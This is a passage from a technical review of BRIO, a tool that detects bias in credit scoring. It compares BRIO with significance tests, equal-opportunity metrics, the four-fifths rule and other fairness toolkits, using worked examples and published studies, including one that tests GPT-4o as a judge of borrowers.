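The June paper called its scorecard generally fair, while the November paper reported that its scorecard introduced new bias. Both studies used the same dataset, software library, distance and level of rigour. Their conclusions differ partly because the June paper relied on an average over three features, while the November paper judged each feature separately. The individual hazards for gender and age increased in both studies.

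The scorecard's age hazard was still about 16 times as large in November (0.1480) as in June (0.00946). One reason may be the different age bands. Only the November study put people over 60 in their own band, which had about 50 borrowers, so a few decisions could shift its rate noticeably.

The conditioning variables also matter. November's two variables create 15 subgroups, many of them potentially large enough to test. June's six create far smaller subgroups, which BRIO either skips or gives little weight because they contain few people. The November totals also add the subgroup hazards to an overall comparison that already includes everyone. The June formula is a sum too, but the headline risk reported in June is an average of the results across features.

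None of this explains the results for gender. There are only two gender groups, so the age bands are irrelevant. The overall comparison contributed 0.0695 in November, whereas the total gender hazard in June was 0.00226. Conditioning variables can only add to a hazard, so the overall comparison in June must have passed or contributed almost nothing. The two studies most likely used different scorecards or cut-offs, but the November paper does not state its cut-off. The software may also have calculated the hazards differently. Until someone reruns both studies with the same settings, their hazards should not be compared.

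### Later uses

BRIO has since appeared in a comparison of conventional credit models with generative AI. *Comparing Credit Risk Estimates in the Gen-AI Era* (Lavecchia, Fadanelli and colleagues, 2025) tested eight ways of asking GPT-4o, a 2024 OpenAI model, to judge borrowers from the German dataset. All seven authors work at CRIF, and two of them co-wrote the June 2024 paper. The new study did use held-out data, with 700 records for training and 300 for testing. Its logistic regression separated good from bad borrowers about as well as the June scorecard, so the June AUC of 0.8 is at least plausible for new applicants.

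The logistic regression had a BRIO risk of 0.131, while the GPT-4o versions ranged from 0.064 to 0.131. Lavecchia and colleagues conclude that generative AI leads to lower bias overall. But the version with the lowest BRIO risk classified only 53.3% of borrowers correctly, while labelling every borrower low-risk would have been right about 70% of the time. A model that judges borrowers poorly can still treat groups similarly, so this version's low BRIO risk is not a reason to use it.

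The average risk was about 0.099 for table-based prompts and 0.077 for prose prompts, which contradicts the authors' claim that BRIO favours the table-based ones. The two kinds of prompt may also have contained different information. In the printed examples, the same borrower is a foreign worker in the table-based prompt and a domestic worker in the prose one.

The paper does not report its distance, threshold or conditioning variables. Its logistic regression has a risk about 22 times that of the June scorecard, but without those settings nobody can tell whether the model was less fair or the test was different.

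*Mercati finanziari e transizione digitale* (Ammannati, Canepa and colleagues, 2025), an Italian collection on digital finance, includes a short chapter on BRIO and credit scoring by the same five researchers who wrote the November study. The chapter's title mentions both detecting and mitigating bias, but the table of contents lists mitigation and revenue analysis under future prospects.

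## What a BRIO result shows beside standard fairness metrics

If BRIO finds no violation, the model gave the groups similar outputs, but it may still have made more mistakes about one group than another. A gap that BRIO flags as a violation may be due to chance. Other fairness metrics can check for unequal error rates, and significance tests can check for chance. Their results can contradict BRIO's on the same data.

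### Wrongful refusals

Suppose a lender has two groups of 1,000 applicants. In each group, 800 people would repay, and the model approves 700.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| All applicants approved | 700 of 1,000 (70%) | 700 of 1,000 (70%) |
| Good payers approved | 680 of 800 (85%) | 600 of 800 (75%) |
| Bad payers approved | 20 of 200 (10%) | 100 of 200 (50%) |

BRIO reports a distance of zero because the approval rates are equal. But the model refuses 200 good payers in group B and 120 in group A, so it fails equal opportunity.

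BRIO can also report a violation when a model has not wrongly refused anyone. If 80% of men and 70% of women would repay, a perfect model approves exactly those people. BRIO then measures a total variation distance of 0.10 and reports a violation.

The two criteria can also give different results on real credit data. In *The Fairness of Credit Scoring Models* (*Management Science*, January 2026), Christophe Hurlin, Christophe Pérignon and Sébastien Saurin ran significance tests on six kinds of model trained on the German Credit data. The p-value from such a test is the probability of seeing a gap at least this large if the groups did not really differ. For a neural network that did not use gender as an input, the p-value was 0.007 for demographic parity and 0.66 for equal opportunity. So there was strong evidence that approval rates differed between the groups labelled men and women, but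 no evidence that good payers in one group were approved less often than good payers in the other.

Coraglia and colleagues have a reasonable defence for ignoring outcomes. A new applicant has no outcome yet, and the 2023 paper points out that matching the training data may be undesirable when those data are biased. They also run BRIO on recorded defaults for comparison. For the perfect model, the distance is 0.10 in both runs, which shows that the model added nothing to it. The comparison doesn't help with groups A and B, because they have equal repayment rates and equal approval rates, so both runs give zero.

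A user who has repayment records can do better by conditioning on the recorded outcome. BRIO then compares the groups separately among people who repaid and people who defaulted. The comparison among people who repaid amounts to an equal opportunity test. In the example, the total variation distance is 0.10 among people who repaid and 0.40 among those who defaulted. Coraglia and colleagues conditioned only on financial features, but the package accepts any column in the table. The lender has outcomes only for people it lent to, so this comparison works for a new model tested on past borrowers but not for applicants the lender turned away.

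### Direction and scale

A divergence measures how much two groups' outcomes differ but not which group does better, so it can mislead a user who compares a model with the recorded defaults. Suppose 80% of men and 70% of women repaid, but the model approves 70% of men and 80% of women. The total variation distance between men and women is 0.10 in both cases, so the disparity appears unchanged even though the model has reversed it.

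The scale is also unfamiliar. Many American practitioners use the four-fifths rule, which comes from employment guidelines that the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission adopted in 1978. Under this rule, federal agencies generally treat a group's selection rate as evidence of adverse impact if it is less than 80% of the highest group's rate. Approval rates of 80% and 62% fail the rule because their ratio is 0.775. Their Jensen-Shannon divergence is about 0.029, which passes at low rigour if the automatic threshold is slightly above the bottom of its range.

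Total variation can also miss a failure of the four-fifths rule when approvals are rare. If a lender approves 10% of one group and 7% of another, the ratio is 0.70, but the distance is only 0.03 and can pass at low rigour.

Jensen-Shannon divergence also gives more weight to gaps near 0% or 100%. A four-point gap between approval rates of 98% and 94% scores about 0.008, while the same gap between 52% and 48% scores about 0.001. Only the first can be a violation at high rigour. One argument for this weighting is that rejections triple in the first case and hardly change in the second, but a reader who sees only the divergence can't tell which case it is. A BRIO report should therefore always include each group's approval rate.

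### Chance differences

Even a model that treats two groups identically will produce slightly different approval rates in any sample. The table shows how often this difference would exceed BRIO's thresholds by chance if the true approval rate were 70% in both groups and the user chose total variation as the distance measure.

| People per group | Threshold 0.005 | Threshold 0.0275 | Threshold 0.05 |
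|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 91% | 74% | 59% |
| 500 | 86% | 35% | 8% |
| 5,000 | 58% | 0.3% | under 0.1% |

With 500 people per group, a threshold of 0.0275 produces a false alarm about a third of the time. Coraglia and colleagues rightly make the automatic threshold more lenient for small groups, but sampling error is ten times larger with 50 people per group than with 5,000, while the low-rigour threshold cannot even double.

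Jensen-Shannon has the opposite problem: it can miss real gaps. With 500 people per group, it gives a false alarm less than 1% of the time, even at the strictest automatic threshold. But if the true approval rates were 70% and 65%, it would detect the gap in only about one sample in six.

For a yes/no output and two groups of equal size, the user can test a Jensen-Shannon divergence for significance by multiplying it by 1.386 and by the total number of people. The product is the likelihood-ratio statistic, and a value above 3.84 is significant at the 5% level. With 1,000 people, any divergence above about 0.0028 is significant, so some significant gaps fall below BRIO's strictest threshold of 0.005. This probably happened in the November 2024 study, which found no gender violation in the recorded German defaults. A standard chi-squared test on the same default counts gives a p-value of about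 0.017.

Hurlin and colleagues' test lets the user set the false-alarm rate in advance, usually at 5%, and can combine the evidence from several risk classes into one result. BRIO tests each subgroup separately, so false alarms accumulate. For example, if 15 subgroups each had 50 men and 50 women, and the true approval rate were 70% for both sexes in every subgroup, BRIO would report about nine false violations using total variation at a threshold of 0.05, and all of them would count towards the hazard.

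A significance test is not a complete replacement, though. With 10,000 people per group and approval rates around 70%, a gap of 1.3 percentage points is already significant, but few people would call that discrimination. The user needs to know how large the gap is and how precisely the data measure it, so a confidence interval for the difference in approval rates is more useful than either verdict alone.

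A significance test also does not fix the problem of testing a model on its own training data. On the Taiwanese credit-card data, Hurlin and colleagues got a p-value of 0.069 for demographic parity when they tested a decision tree on the customers it was trained on, and 0.64 when they tested it on other customers. For the same reason, the hazards of the June 2024 scorecard may not carry over to new applicants.

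Subgroup tests need far more data than overall ones, because each conditioning variable multiplies the number of subgroups. A related problem arises when estimating total variation over many features at once. According to HumanCompatible's *Bias Detection*, the documentation for a competing toolkit, the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of features. For the toolkit's own measure, the maximum subgroup discrepancy, it grows only linearly.

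This problem is less severe when BRIO compares a yes/no output across two groups, because it has only two rates to estimate. It becomes severe again once the user adds conditioning variables.

### Proxies among the conditioning variables

The subgroup check can hide a real disparity. In the earlier example, the lender approved 80% of the men and 70% of the women, but the gap disappeared when the user compared men and women with similar savings.

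Whether that clears the lender depends on facts BRIO doesn't use, such as how reliably people without savings repay. Savings are a partial proxy for gender in that example. Guessing that everyone with savings was a man and everyone without savings was a woman would be right 70% of the time. If people without savings repay just as reliably as people with them, the lender has no good reason to penalise them, but BRIO's result would be the same.

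US law separates these two issues. According to Hurlin and colleagues, a plaintiff must show that a lending practice affected a protected group disproportionately, and the lender must then show a business necessity. BRIO's overall test helps the plaintiff show the disproportionate effect. If the gap vanishes in a subgroup check, that does not establish business necessity, because the lender still has to show that the conditioning variable predicts repayment.

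The user can check whether savings predict repayment by running BRIO on the recorded defaults, with savings in place of the sensitive feature. If the distance is close to zero, savings do not predict repayment and cannot justify the gap. To see how close a proxy savings are for the sensitive feature, the user can calculate Cramér's V, a measure of association that runs from 0 (none) to 1 (complete). Hurlin and colleagues plot it for every input, once against gender and once against default. In the savings example, Cramér's V between savings and gender is about 0.41.

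Coraglia and colleagues leave the choice of variables to the user. In the 2024 paper, they chose six features from the borrowers' financial history because these seemed relevant to repayment and "reasonably legitimate" as criteria. They suggest these features partly explain the model's behaviour towards women, but they do not report how strongly each is associated with gender, age or nationality. Credit history is an awkward choice when the sensitive feature is age, because young people have had less time to build one.

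Checking variables one at a time is not enough either, since several together can reveal gender. In the German data, no input was strongly associated with both gender and default, yet the neural network that did not use gender still failed demographic parity. When Hurlin and colleagues removed one suspect input at a time and retrained a decision tree, the new tree still failed in three of six cases.

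Instead of picking the variables by hand, the user can let a clustering algorithm sort borrowers into similar classes, as Hurlin and colleagues did, and compare the groups within each class. However, the algorithm can also sort people by proxies for the protected trait. Hurlin and colleagues warn that conditional parity can hurt the group it should protect. In car insurance, for example, women have fewer severe accidents than men with the same driving record, so equal premiums would overcharge women.

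Ceragioli and Primiero, two members of the wider BRIO effort, have started work on a more direct approach. Their paper *A Proof System with Causal Labels (Part II)* (2025) extends a variant of the logic behind BRIO to counterfactual fairness, which requires that the decision stay the same in a hypothetical world where the applicant belonged to another group. For a woman without savings, that means also considering whether she would have had savings as a man. *Part I* (2025) covers individual fairness and intersectionality, which concerns people who belong to several groups at once, such as older women. Both papers came out in July 2025, after the last update to the BRIO package. The approach also needs assumptions about which features gender influences, and these cannot be derived from a table of outputs.

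### Finding the cause and repairing it

BRIO does not repair the bias it finds. The 2024 paper's only suggestion is to move the cut-off, which changes who gets a loan but does not identify the cause of the disparity.

Hurlin and colleagues look for the cause of a gap by setting one input to the same value for every applicant, rescoring everyone with the model, and repeating the fairness test. If the gap is no longer significant, that input contributed to it. They applied this to a decision tree that failed demographic parity with a p-value of 0.022, and found six such inputs. The repair that reduced accuracy least was to treat everyone as having no telephone. The p-value rose to 0.52 and the AUC fell only from 0.839 to 0.833, but approved loans dropped from 828 to 774. On average, the repairs raised the cost of misclassified borrowers by 11.5% to 14.5%, depending on how costly a default was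 assumed to be. However, three of the twelve repairs, including the telephone repair, lowered the cost when a default counted twice as much as a wrongful refusal.

A BRIO user could do the same thing by changing an input, running the model on everyone again and giving BRIO the new outputs. This requires access to the model, so an auditor who has only a table of past outputs can't do it.

Alcarva (2026), in *Algorithmic Fairness as a Risk-Management Problem in Banking and Insurance*, applies standard metrics to 20,000 applications to a digital lender in southern Europe. The models did not use sensitive features, but a logistic regression still disadvantaged a subgroup defined by ethnicity and socioeconomic status. The disparate-impact ratio, which divides the disadvantaged group's approval rate by the other group's, was 0.67. The equal-opportunity difference was −0.165, so good payers in the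 disadvantaged group were 16.5 percentage points less likely to be approved than good payers in the other group. A reader can see at once which group was worse off and that the ratio is below the four-fifths rule's threshold of 0.8.

A neural network predicted default better (an AUC of 0.792 compared with 0.734) but had a ratio of only 0.58. Alcarva then tried several repairs, including reweighing, which changes how much each training record counts. Reweighing raised the ratio to 0.85 and lowered the AUC by 1.1 points. BRIO could have detected the original disparity, but it would not have offered a way to reduce it, and it could not have measured the effect on good payers without the repayment records.

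### BRIO and other toolkits

Several widely used toolkits both detect and repair bias. Das, Uddin and colleagues (2025), in *Applications and Challenges of Fairness APIs in Machine Learning Software*, examined 204 public code repositories that used any of 13 fairness libraries, such as Fairlearn and AI Fairness 360. The most common repairs put fairness constraints on the model during training. MinBZK, a Dutch government site that compares such toolkits, lists Holistic AI as another that both measures and mitigates bias. Das and colleagues found, however, that developers often struggled to work out what fairness meant in their case and how to check the result of a repair.

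BRIO can test a model without retraining it or seeing inside it, which is a useful advantage over methods that have to do either. Some standard fairness metrics share this advantage. Anyone can calculate a difference in approval rates from the same two columns that BRIO uses, and calculating equal opportunity requires only the recorded outcome as well.

A better reason to choose BRIO is that it can handle outputs with more than two values. Suppose a lender offers men a low interest rate 50% of the time, a high rate 30% of the time and no loan 20% of the time, while women get the low rate 30% of the time, the high rate 50% and no loan 20%. Both groups are approved 80% of the time, so comparing approval rates shows no difference. BRIO gives a total variation distance of 0.20 and a Jensen-Shannon divergence of about 0.036. However, it ignores the order of the categories, so moving people from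 the best rate to the second best counts as much as moving them from the best rate to a refusal.

The subgroup search and the combined score are BRIO's most ambitious features. In 2024 Coraglia and colleagues wrote that, to their knowledge, no other tool combined the risk of fairness violations across all the selected sensitive features into one measure, but that claim is now too broad. The toolkit in *humancompatible.detect* (2025) accepts several protected attributes at once and returns the largest gap between any subgroup and everyone else. It also identifies the subgroup, so a lender might learn that the gap is 20 percentage points and affects older women. *FanFAIR* (Gallese, Scantamburlo and Manzoni, 2025) also combines several characteristics into one fairness score, but it scores datasets, not models.

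BRIO's formula, an average of weighted violations, still seems to be unique to it, but it isn't clearly an advantage. Adding a feature with no disparity lowers BRIO's average but not HumanCompatible's maximum. A maximum can be unreliable in another way, because the largest of many gaps may come from a small subgroup and be due in large part to chance. But for a lender that has to act on the result, a gap in percentage points and the name of the affected group are more useful than a risk of 0.00584.

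No one outside the team appears to have published an evaluation of BRIO. The closest is the 2025 comparison with GPT-4o by employees of CRIF, but two of those employees had co-written the June 2024 paper, and the group used BRIO to judge other models without checking BRIO itself. It would not be hard for an independent evaluator to simulate applicants with a known gap between groups, vary the size of the gap and the number of applicants, and count how often each BRIO setting misses a real disparity or reports a false one.
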